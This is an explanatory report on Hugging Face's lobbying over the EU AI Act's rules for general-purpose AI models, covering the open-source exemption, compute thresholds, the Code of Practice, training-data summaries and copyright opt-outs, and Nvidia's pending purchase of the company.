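# Hugging Face's EU policy advocacy for open-source general-purpose AI

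## Hugging Face and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

The company Hugging Face runs the main public website for sharing AI models and datasets. Three French entrepreneurs living in New York founded it in 2016, according to *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026). Since 2023, its policy staff have tried to influence the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, especially how the Act treats developers who release their models openly.

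The website, known as the Hub, works much like a public code repository. A developer uploads a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model behaves) with a description and a licence. Anyone else can then download, run and alter the model. A model shared this way is called open-weight, regardless of its licence and even if its training data is secret. In September 2026 NVIDIA, the chipmaker that has agreed to buy the company, said the Hub had more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. Hugging Face also maintains Transformers, a software library that many developers use to load and run models.

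Hugging Face offers public hosting for free and earns its money by selling businesses services such as enterprise accounts, private storage and computing power. Its annualised revenue had reached roughly $150 million by September 2026, according to Estrada (2026), *Nvidia’s $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang’s vision*, and the company has said it is nearing profitability. It also trains its own small models, including the SmolLM family of language models.

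The most visible people in Hugging Face's EU policy work are Yacine Jernite, who leads research on machine learning and society; Irene Solaiman, who was Head of Global Policy when she gave evidence to the UK House of Lords in 2023; Bruna Trevelin, a lawyer; and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, who has combined EU policy with applied research. On its policy papers page, Hugging Face describes this work as "rooted in the expertise of our many researchers and developers" and contrasts it with a communications or global affairs department. The staff's backgrounds fit that description, though they work for a company with a commercial stake in the rules.

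### What the law requires of model developers

The AI Act distinguishes a model, the trained core, from a system, the product that someone builds around it. A system might be a chatbot with its interface and filters, or software that sorts job applications. Most of the Act regulates systems according to their use, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. A company that builds a system on someone else's model is a downstream provider.

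The duties in that chapter fall on the model's provider, meaning the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. For open developers, the most important words of the definition, quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, are "whether for payment or free of charge". A developer that gives its model away therefore still counts as a provider, as does one based outside the EU. When a developer uploads a model to the Hub, the developer remains the provider and Hugging Face does not become one, according to the Commission guidelines, a non-binding document of July 2025 on how the European Commission interprets the GPAI rules.

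It was less clear whether people who adapt existing models would count as providers. Taylor Wessing thought it likely that anyone who fine-tuned a GPAI model into a new one would, which would have included a great many Hub users. Under the guidelines, as a rule of thumb, they become providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

Two thresholds sort the models. Both count floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps of training.

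- Above 10^23 FLOP, a model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, is probably a GPAI model. This figure comes from the guidelines and is only indicative.
- Above 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times more, the Act presumes that a GPAI model has capabilities at or near the frontier and so carries systemic risk.

Hugging Face's own SmolLM3, released in July 2025, shows where the lower line falls. It has about 3 billion parameters and trained on about 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

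6 × (3 × 10^9) × (11 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is twice the indicative figure for a GPAI model and one-fiftieth of the figure for systemic risk. So a model that its developer markets as small can fall under the GPAI rules, and Hugging Face has an interest in those rules as both a provider and a host of models.

Article 53 sets four duties for every GPAI provider. Providers must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. They must give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights reservations, the machine-readable notices copyright holders use to opt out of text and data mining. This copyright duty applies wherever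 the training took place, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) points out. Finally, providers must publish a summary of the model's training content using the AI Office's template.

Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 applies only to providers of GPAI models with systemic risk. They must carry out model evaluations that include adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

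Under the open-source exemption, a provider need not prepare either set of documentation or appoint a representative if the model's licence is free and open, its weights are public and it is not monetised. The copyright policy and the training-data summary remain compulsory. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

### From proposal to enforcement

The rules for models came late in the drafting of the Act, and much of their practical content came later still.

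| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act, with no chapter on general-purpose models |
| December 2022 | The Council, which represents the member governments, adopts a text that adds general-purpose AI |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts a text with duties for "foundation models" |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a common text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
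| November 2024, December 2024, March 2025 | Independent experts circulate three drafts of the Code of Practice |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The GPAI duties start to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The "digital omnibus" amending the Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers over GPAI providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |

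The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that GPAI providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter to Article 55. Andrews reported for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the final text was due in May 2025 but arrived three weeks before the duties began. Providers therefore had little time to adapt.

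Hugging Face has not signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, and neither Hugging Face nor Nvidia was among them. Signing is optional, and providers may demonstrate compliance by other means. Smaller companies can evidently sign too, since the list includes Pleias and LINAGORA, two French developers of open models, as well as Google and OpenAI.

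Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine non-compliant providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information.

The omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the Act, left the core GPAI duties in place. It postpones obligations for many high-risk systems, adds prohibited practices and widens the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Negotiators kept the original timetable for GPAI models in their political agreement in May, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* (2026). The change closest to the GPAI rules concerns supervision.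 CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for overseeing a system when the same provider makes the underlying model. This change matters more to a company with its own chatbot than to a developer who only publishes weights.

### What Hugging Face submitted

The company's own list of its European policy papers has ten entries:

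- July 2023: comments on the proposed AI Act
- October 2023: answers to a questionnaire from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on how data protection law applies to AI models (the entry sits between September and November 2024 in the list, so the year may be a slip)
- January 2024: response on transparency reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms
- September 2024: response to the AI Office's consultation on general-purpose AI
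- November 2024: comments on the first draft of the Code of Practice
- December 2024: further comments on that draft's treatment of systemic risks
- December 2024: an open-source guide to the AI Act, written for developers
- January 2025: comments on the second draft of the Code
- March 2025: comments on the third draft
- May 2025: response to the Commission's request for input on clarifying the GPAI rules

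Most of this work took place between September 2024 and May 2025, after legislators had settled the text of the Act and while officials and experts were deciding what it would mean in practice. At that stage, a technically informed comment is more likely to change a form or a definition than to reopen the law. The European list ends in May 2025 and has no entry on the omnibus, although the American list continues to March 2026.

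A list of papers is a poor measure of influence because it leaves out meetings and money. LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026) counts 173 companies and industry associations that each declare spending at least €1 million a year on lobbying the EU institutions, for a declared total of €381.75 million. This report has no comparable public estimate of what Hugging Face's campaign cost, so the company's written arguments are the best evidence of what it wanted.

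### Whose interests the company represents

Hugging Face presents itself as a voice for the people who use the Hub, many of them researchers, volunteers and small firms. Its interests partly overlap with theirs. A rule that makes a small developer afraid to publish a model harms the developer and also deprives the platform of a model. But Hugging Face can profit from openness while the people who supply the models earn nothing from it. Eric Hartford, who created an open-weight model called Dolphin, complained to Forlini that the company "never found a way for us to monetize our creations".

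The planned sale to Nvidia makes the question more pressing. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train and run AI models, and it has held a minority stake in Hugging Face since a 2023 funding round that valued the company at $4.5 billion. Hugging Face reportedly turned down a further $500 million from Nvidia in 2025 because it did not want a single dominant investor (Fortune, 2026), though its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has not confirmed the offer. In the summer of 2026 Delangue approached Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about a deal. He told CNBC that open-source AI "needed more resources, more scale, more visibility" (Euronews, 2026). On 3 September Nvidia announced that it would buy the whole company for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its annualised revenue.

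Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. In October the US Justice Department was examining whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI and use it against rivals, according to a Reuters report summarised in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). On 4 December the companies still aimed to close in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory clearance, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

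An EU merger review is possible, though probably not automatic. The EU's lower turnover test generally requires at least two of the merging companies to earn more than €100 million each in the EU. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about €130 million, so it would have to earn more than three-quarters of that in the EU to qualify. The Commission can still review a smaller deal if a national authority with the power to call it in refers it. This happened with Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli startup Run:ai, according to the law firm Weil. Nvidia is challenging that precedent in court, and in March 2026 its lawyers argued that the practice affected all of the company's transactions, according to Boyce (2026), in *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an ‘unlawful attempt’ to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*. No EU filing for the Hugging Face deal had become public by early December.

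Nvidia has its own reasons to want open models to spread, which poses a difficulty for EU policy. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, estimates that seven companies supply about 70% of Nvidia's revenue, and several of them are developing rival chips. Cheap, plentiful models would give Nvidia a wider range of customers. Nvidia is also, by its own count, the largest contributor of open models and data to the Hub, with more than 500 models. Lighter duties for open developers could therefore benefit one of the world's richest companies as well as a university laboratory. This criticism applies less to Hugging Face's past advocacy, because the company made all ten of its listed European contributions before it agreed to the sale, when Nvidia was one investor among several.

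Delangue's reply is that Hugging Face will remain an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team", DW reported. Nvidia has promised that developers will stay free to choose their models, cloud services and hardware. It has a commercial reason to keep that promise, since developers who felt pushed towards its products could take their models elsewhere. Hartford doubts that the promise will last. New models depend on support in the Transformers library, and an owner that sells chips has an incentive to favor its own, even without a conspiracy. Nvidia's announcement covers access to the platform and choice of hardware, but it contains no commitment about the positions that Hugging Face's policy staff will take in Brussels once Nvidia employs them.

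## Deciding which open models are exempt

Hugging Face began arguing for lighter duties on open models before the exemption existed. In July 2023, while Parliament and the Council were negotiating a common text of the AI Act from the versions each had adopted, Hugging Face and five other organisations sent the negotiators a joint position paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023). The other signatories were GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting platform; EleutherAI and LAION, non-profit groups that build open models and datasets; Creative Commons, which writes standard open licences; and Open Future, a European think tank.

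### The requests of 2023

The six organisations made five recommendations:

- define "AI component", a term that Parliament's text used without explaining it
- make clear that developing open components together and posting them in public repositories does not bring developers under the Act
- create an AI Office that works with open-source developers
- exempt research and development, including limited testing in real-world conditions
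- set duties for "foundation models" in proportion to how people build and use them

Most of the signatories' detailed criticism concerned the last point. Parliament's Article 28b imposed the same duties on all foundation models, roughly what the final Act calls GPAI models, and Parliament's exemption for open-source components appeared not to cover them. The signatories thought the biggest obstacle would be the quality management system, because it assumes a finished product and staff who know the law. A requirement to involve independent experts might force volunteers to pay contractors. Only the operator of a computing cluster can log its energy use accurately, and open projects usually borrow their clusters. Nobody in a loose group of volunteers could promise to keep records for ten years. EleutherAI had worked for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

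These are good arguments about small and informal developers, but they have little to do with openness, since a start-up with a closed model could have the same trouble with quality management. The objection to outside experts is also weaker than it seems, because the signatories accepted the clause containing that requirement as a baseline duty for everyone. They presumably objected to hiring auditors rather than to assessing risks.

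Their alternative had two tiers. Duties of transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment would apply to every foundation model on the market. The remaining duties would apply only to models that were in commercial use or passed a threshold, which the AI Office would set and review. The final Act has a similar structure, but it exempts open developers from the technical documentation that the signatories had been willing to accept.

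In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman had already set out six levels of access to a model: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's site, available through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Wider access lets more outsiders study and adapt a model but leaves the developer with less power and less control over misuse. A law that distinguishes only between open and closed models would treat a model released only as weights the same as one released with its data, code and documentation.

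The final Act met many of the 2023 requests, at least in part.

| Request | Final law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Define AI components | A recital describes open-source components, but the articles contain no definition | Partly granted |
| Keep open development and public repositories outside the Act | The host is not the provider, but a developer who uploads a GPAI model can be | Partly granted |
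| An AI Office open to outside developers | The Commission houses the Office, and the Act adds an advisory forum | Granted |
| Exempt research | The Act excludes models made solely for research | Granted |
| Allow limited real-world testing | The exclusion for pre-market development does not extend to it | Refused |
| Reserve the heaviest duties for models above a threshold | Extra duties start at 10^25 FLOP, a figure the Commission can adjust | Granted |
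| Spare open projects quality management systems | GPAI providers have no such duty | Granted |
| Spare them energy logs and ten-year records | These duties belong to the documentation and representation rules, which exempt providers escape | Granted for exempt models |

A match in the table does not prove Hugging Face's influence, because the French, German and Italian governments were also pressing for lighter rules on foundation models in late 2023. The exemption is all or nothing, so it does not reflect Solaiman's gradient.

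### The test as it stands

Two days after the GPAI duties began to apply, Hugging Face published a guide for developers, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025). Its co-authors came from the Linux Foundation and Mozilla, according to MLex's *Hugging Face releases EU AI Act guide for open-source developers* (2025). The guide mostly agrees with the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) but is more reassuring in places.

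A developer first has to determine whether the Act applies at all. It excludes models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The guide describes this exclusion as covering work "primarily aimed" at releasing a model as a scientific artifact, which is a looser standard. A university that publishes a model for research but also invites companies to use it could meet the guide's standard but not the Act's.

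A developer is also a provider only if it supplies a model "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays, and what counts as commercial is unsettled. Under the Blue Guide, the EU's general guidance on product rules, the answer depends on how regularly someone supplies a product, what the product is and what the supplier intends, and occasional supplies by hobbyists normally do not count. Hugging Face and its co-authors also point to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, under which free software that its maker does not monetise is not a commercial activity. They concede that this wording probably does not bind anyone interpreting the AI Act. The European Commission lists a first upload to a public hub as an example of placing a model on the market. A hobbyist has a good argument that the law does not apply, but a company that regularly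 publishes models should assume that it does.

A provider whose model falls below the systemic-risk threshold can then claim the open-source exemption if it meets three conditions.

- **Licence.** Anyone must be free to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If one of these rights is missing, the exemption fails. The guidelines rule out research-only licences, bans on redistribution, and licences that require a new agreement once a product has more than a certain number of users. Requiring credit, or requiring others to share their versions on the same terms, is acceptable.
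- **Public weights and information.** The provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use. This includes at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities, limitations, and whatever technical means others need to build it into a system. An upload with no description would therefore fail.
- **No monetisation.** The provider cannot charge for the model, sell commercial licences beside a free academic one, or host it only on a site that charges or shows paid advertisements. Optional paid support and premium versions are allowed.

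Demanding personal data in return for access also counts as monetisation, unless the provider uses the data strictly for security. This could affect some developers who "gate" their models on the Hub, meaning that users must share their username and email address before downloading them. Gating a model to screen out dangerous users probably doesn't count as monetisation, but collecting addresses for a sales team does.

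Even an exempt provider must have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary. The European Commission explains that publishing weights makes a model fairly transparent but does not necessarily reveal what data it was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright.

### Fine-tuning and the 2025 consultation

People who adapt a model become providers if their changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical test is whether the adaptation used more than one-third of the computing used to train the original model.

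That limit is more generous than it may sound. Compute is usually estimated by multiplying parameters by tokens, and fine-tuning every parameter of a model doesn't change how many there are, so someone doing this exceeds the limit only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For SmolLM3, that would be about 3.7 trillion tokens. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports using about 8 billion tokens for the developers' own supervised fine-tuning, less than a four-hundredth of that amount. Anyone who does exceed the limit has to document only the modification and the data used for it.

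If a fine-tuner doesn't know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary GPAI model. For a large model, this can be much stricter than a limit based on the actual compute, so developers who keep their training details secret can create legal work for those who fine-tune their models.

The Commission had first considered a stricter limit. In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* proposed a fixed limit of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for modifications, regardless of the original model's size. Someone fine-tuning SmolLM3 would have reached it after about 170 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of what the current rule allows.

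The final guidelines moved towards open developers on three other points:

- The indicative threshold for a GPAI model rose from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. A model with 1 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, at 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, would have crossed the first line but falls well below the second. The Commission explained that the smaller examples behind its earlier figure were research models from non-commercial groups, which it did not consider representative of what the Act should cover.
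- The draft treated paid technical support and other services as monetisation. The final text permits them if they are optional, which suits a company like Hugging Face that gives models away and sells services around them.
- The draft allowed licence conditions only on credit and on the terms of redistribution. The final text also allows some restrictions on dangerous uses.

Hugging Face responded to this consultation, but others also tried to influence the result. An unsigned 2025 submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, called for a narrow definition of monetisation that would exclude paid hosting and fine-tuning. It also asked the Commission to treat proprietary platforms as online repositories and to raise the systemic-risk threshold tenfold, which suggests that its author both builds and hosts large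 models. Readers can therefore see from the final text which way the Commission moved, but can't tell whose comments persuaded it.

### SmolLM3 and BLOOM

Two models that Hugging Face helped create show how the test works in an easy case and a hard one. BLOOM is a multilingual language model from BigScience, a year-long project of more than 1,200 researchers that used a French public supercomputer. According to BigScience, the model has 176 billion parameters and was trained on about 366 billion tokens.

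| | SmolLM3 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 × 10^9 | 1.76 × 10^11 |
| Training tokens | 1.12 × 10^13 | 3.66 × 10^11 |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | about 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP | about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Compared with 10^23 (GPAI) | twice | nearly four times |
| Compared with 10^25 (systemic risk) | one-fiftieth | about one-twenty-sixth |

BLOOM has almost 60 times as many parameters as SmolLM3 but took only about twice as much computing to train, because SmolLM3 trained on far more text. SmolLM3's later training on long documents and reasoning adds only about 2% to that model's total computing. Both are probably GPAI models, and neither is close to the systemic-risk threshold.

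SmolLM3 should qualify for the exemption because it is free to download under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, comes with a detailed account of its design, and can be used without Hugging Face's paid services. The commercial-activity argument is unlikely to help, because the model comes from a company. Hugging Face released it on 8 July 2025, less than four weeks before the duties began, so the company has until August 2027 to meet the duties the exemption doesn't cover.

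BLOOM is harder to classify because its Responsible AI License, or RAIL, forbids certain uses. These include giving medical advice, some uses in law enforcement, and publishing generated text without saying that a machine wrote it. Anyone who shares a modified version must pass the restrictions on. BigScience meant the license as a compromise between openness and preventing harm.

Hugging Face and its co-authors cite paragraph 83 of the guidelines as excluding licences with acceptable-use restrictions. That paragraph's examples are commercial limits, bans on distribution and thresholds for the number of users, none of which describes BLOOM's restrictions. Those restrictions conflict more clearly with paragraph 80, which says a licence should impose no limits on use beyond credit and sharing terms. Paragraph 84 does allow proportionate safety terms for uses that pose a significant risk to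 public safety, security or fundamental rights.

The bans on medical advice and on some police uses might fit paragraph 84. The rule on labelling machine-written text is less likely to fit, because it also applies to harmless uses. BLOOM's licence looks more likely to fail than to pass, though the Commission could reasonably decide otherwise. The submission in the German lobby register argued for accepting licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, and rejecting RAIL and Meta's Llama 4 licence. This rule would be easier to apply, but it would give developers a reason to drop restrictions they had added for safety.

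The research exclusion might cover BLOOM. The 2023 position paper called it one of several models that are "first and foremost research artifacts", intended for downstream use after adaptation. But the exclusion requires research to be the "sole purpose", and the paper also praised a chat system that others had built on BLOOM. It is also unclear who would have to comply, because a consortium's coordinator is usually the provider but the Commission would decide case by case. If BLOOM did lose the exemption, its provider would have to prepare documentation by August 2027. This would probably take little work, since BigScience has already published much of the necessary information.

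### Open-washing and concentrated power

Critics of the exemption argue that it rewards the wrong kind of openness. In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse compared more than 45 text and image systems on 14 aspects of openness, including data, code, documentation and licensing. They found that many systems described by their developers as open source were open-weight at best, with little information about their training data, a practice they call "open-washing". They agree with Solaiman that openness comes in degrees, and warn against judging it by a single feature such as the licence.

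The BLOOM case supports their argument. BloomZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, came near the top of their openness ranking. Yet it could miss the Act's exemption because of its licence, while a model with secret training data could qualify if it had an Apache licence.

Part of the 2023 position paper also supports the critics. EleutherAI and its co-signatories argued that source code is usually enough to understand ordinary software, but that nobody can understand an AI system without knowing how its developers trained it. Their best example was Lensa, an app that produced sexualised pictures of women. A reporter could trace the problem to particular images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, the model behind the app, because LAION had published the dataset. The reporter could not have done this with open weights alone, and the exemption does not require developers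 to publish their training data.

Some critics would therefore make the training data part of the definition. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI requires detailed information about the data but not the data itself. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software, objected that this weakens the meaning of open source. The usual reply is that developers often have no right to republish copyrighted or personal material, so a strict rule would exclude nearly every large language model. The EU leaves data out of the exemption's conditions and requires every provider to supply a summary of the training data. That is a sensible compromise for copyright, but someone investigating bias needs a searchable dataset, which a summary cannot replace.

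David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make a broader objection in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They accept that open models let people inspect, reuse and extend existing work. But they argue that openness alone does not disperse power, because a few large companies still control most of the computing power, data and development tools. Hugging Face and its allies had addressed this concern in 2023, arguing that groups can pool resources to train a model and others can then adapt it at a fraction of the cost.

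Both sides are right about different stages of development. Fine-tuning is cheap, and open weights let many more people do it. Training is expensive even for a small model. SmolLM3 took 24 days to train on 384 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 221,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $440,000 at an illustrative $2 an hour. BigScience and EleutherAI managed larger projects because others granted them computing time.

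The exemption also does not depend on a developer's means, although the 2023 argument relied heavily on volunteers who could not afford to comply. A company as rich as Nvidia can claim it for any qualifying model, while a volunteer group that forbids commercial use cannot. Limiting the exemption to small developers would have fitted the original argument better, but would have given large companies less reason to publish their models. Those companies benefit little from the exemption, though, because it spares them only paperwork they could easily afford.

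## Documenting models and their training data

The AI Act requires GPAI providers to produce three kinds of document. An open model that qualifies for the exemption escapes only the first.

| Document | Who reads it | Must an exempt open model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on how the provider built and tested the model | The AI Office and national authorities, on request; downstream providers get a shorter version | No |
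| Copyright policy on how the provider follows EU copyright law | Mainly the provider's own staff | Yes |
| Training-data summary | Anyone | Yes |

The copyright policy and the training-data summary mostly concern people whose work or personal data went into training. EU law lets developers mine text and data they can lawfully access unless the copyright holder has opted out. The policy should ensure that a developer respects opt-outs, and the summary should help copyright holders check whether it did. If they don't know what a developer used, they can't enforce their rights or offer a licence.

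Hugging Face wanted less paperwork for open developers but also more public information about models in general.

### A template for the training-data summary

The AI Office began work on the summary's format with a consultation in summer 2024 that drew over 430 responses, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Hugging Face sent survey answers and a free-text submission that September. In the same consultation, CEPIC (2024), an association of picture agencies, asked for transparency about training inputs, a way to opt out, and licensing.

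In Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, Jernite explained what a good summary of training data would contain. The piece endorsed a template, or "blueprint", proposed by Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation. Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), who wrote the blueprint, thank Jernite and Kaffee for their help, so Hugging Face was partly endorsing its own staff's work.

The Act requires the AI Office to take trade secrets into account. Jernite argued that this means giving them due weight without always deferring to them. He also argued that the template should set simple minimum requirements that a developer with few resources could meet, and that it should include different questions for different sources. A scraped web page and a customer's chat raise different legal issues, and a single set of questions would make the useful details hard to find.

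For scraped pages, Jernite favoured a list of the most-used web domains. FineWeb, a text dataset that Hugging Face released in 2024, draws on 4 million domains. A list of its top 100 would cover 5% of its pages, while the top 1,000 would cover 13% and the top 10,000 would cover 28%.

The final template, published on 24 July 2025, includes a list of this kind. A provider that scraped the web must name the top 10% of domains by volume of content. A small or medium-sized company must name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For a collection as large as FineWeb, a large company would name 400,000 domains, and a smaller one would name 1,000, which cover roughly 13% of the pages. The lower limit saves little work, since a script that ranks 1,000 domains can also rank 400,000, but it makes a small publisher much less likely to find its own site on the list.

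In Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Zuzanna Warso credits the AI Office with adopting the blueprint's categories of data source and its coverage of every stage of training. She objects that the template requires too little detail, with broad ranges for dataset size and only "general descriptions" of how developers processed the data. A provider could write only that it used state-of-the-art filters.

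Warso also thinks the domain rule is ambiguous. The blueprint asked for a separate list for each type of content, such as text, images and video. The official wording could allow a single combined list, in which large text sites might displace the main sources of images. For a text-only model, though, the official rule can be stricter. The blueprint asked for the top 5% or 100,000 domains, which for FineWeb would mean listing at most 200,000 names, compared with 400,000 under the official rule.

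Warso blames industry lobbying for the weaker template, while the European Commission describes it as a balance between transparency and trade secrets. Both could be true, since the companies that lobbied also had trade secrets to protect.

### Wider disclosure and lighter duties

While the AI Office worked on the template, Hugging Face was also commenting on the three drafts of the Code of Practice.

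Hugging Face thought the transparency measures in the first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice were broadly right. In *EU AI Act* (2024), it mainly asked for information meant only for the AI Office to also reach downstream providers and outsiders, preferably through public documentation. It also wanted some of the wording to suit projects with many contributors. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set transparency and copyright duties for all GPAI providers, with exemptions for certain open-source models.

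By March 2025 Hugging Face had won on one point and lost on another. It had argued that some of the documentation requirements were redundant for open models without systemic risk, and the third draft exempted those models from the standard form. But the same draft reduced what other providers had to share. In Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), the company objected that three kinds of information would now go only to authorities:

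- how much energy the model used
- what the provider did about personal or prohibited data
- the results of certain evaluations

Hugging Face argued that downstream providers need this information to judge where they can safely use a model and what further tests to run. It also regretted that these providers would no longer learn what the training data contained. If a company tests a model on questions that were in its training data, the results will be misleadingly good, and the company can't rule this out without knowing the data. The loss of this information could also hurt developers that document their data, because they may attract more than their share of legal scrutiny if their competitors don't.

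The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that also took part in the drafting, similarly complained that the third draft required providers to disclose little to the public beyond contact details.

Asking for both wider disclosure and lighter duties is consistent when an open developer has already published the information required on the form for the AI Office. SmolLM3's developers have put its design, training method and data sources online, so filling in the form would mostly repeat them. But a developer can qualify for the exemption while withholding from the public all three kinds of information on Hugging Face's list, and would not have to prepare that information for the authorities either.

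Many open models have little documentation. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of the Hub in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model. Outsiders can fill part of the gap by running their own evaluations on an open-weight model, but they can't measure the energy used to train it or work out how the developer handled personal data.

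In its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face welcomed the exemption of open developers from the form. It did not propose limiting the exemption to those who publish the information in the form, a condition that could have reconciled its two requests.

Under the final Code, providers of exempt open models do not have to complete the documentation form. Other signatories keep energy figures for the authorities, and the Code only encourages them to consider publishing what they document. Hugging Face got the relief it wanted for open developers but not the wider disclosure.

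### Copyright policies and opt-outs

On copyright, Hugging Face's best argument was for shared opt-out standards. If every developer recognises different signals, a photographer has to learn how each company's crawler works, and a small developer that wants to respect opt-outs has no common tool for finding them. Hugging Face told the drafters that this fragmentation harms both. It later welcomed the third draft's plan to rely on EU processes to decide which opt-out methods count as widely accepted.

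Hugging Face's objection to requiring a separate copyright policy from every developer is weaker. It argued that individual policies would add to fragmentation and burden small developers more than large companies, which can absorb the expense. People who release open models and datasets also can't foresee every use or every country whose law might apply. Hugging Face proposed common guidance on what an acceptable policy looks like at each stage of development. But the Act requires every GPAI provider to have a copyright policy, so the Code's drafters could not remove the duty. They could have offered a standard policy for small developers to adopt, which would have addressed much of the objection.

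Hugging Face also complained that exemptions for small and medium-sized companies, explicit in the second draft, had become unclear in the third.

The hardest disagreement was over third-party datasets. Hugging Face had warned in 2024 that some of the proposed copyright duties were "organizationally incompatible" with open datasets. The second draft still required reasonable efforts to assess whether third-party datasets complied with copyright law, including checks before signing a contract for one. According to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, the third draft reduced this to seeking adequate information on whether the crawlers used to collect the data had followed robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website crawlers should avoid.

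Copyright holders had already thought the second draft too weak. In a letter published by the European Federation of Journalists (2025), organisations of authors and performers told the Commission that the draft seemed to take "several steps backwards" on transparency and copyright. A coalition from the cultural industries complained in its *Joint letters* that it had moved further from the Act's objectives and did not fairly reflect the creative sector's comments.

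There is a good case for having the curator of an open dataset check it once, instead of every developer repeating the work. But the Act's GPAI duties fall on providers of models, and someone who only publishes a dataset isn't one. If developers may rely on the curator and the curator has no duty under these rules, a work collected against its owner's wishes can end up in many models without anyone having been required to check.

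The Open Source Initiative similarly objected to acceptable-use policies, in which developers tell users what they may not do with a model. Its definition of open source rules out restrictions on what people use software for, so a developer that imposed such a policy could no longer call its model open source. The final Code largely avoids this conflict because signatories with openly licensed models only have to warn users in the documentation that the law prohibits infringing uses, and can leave the licence unchanged.

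The final Code keeps the copyright policy, which each signatory must set out in a single document. Signatories agree to follow robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs, and to provide a contact point for complaints. The Code no longer includes the commitment to ask about third-party datasets.

### Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3

Hugging Face's training-data summary for SmolLM3 is dated 25 July 2025, a day after the template appeared and two years before the company's deadline. Hugging Face suggests the summary could serve as an example for open models trained only on public datasets.

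In the first part of the template, on general information, Hugging Face gives a contact address and puts the training data at more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The developers focused on English, French, Spanish, German, Italian and Portuguese, with smaller amounts of nine other languages and some code.

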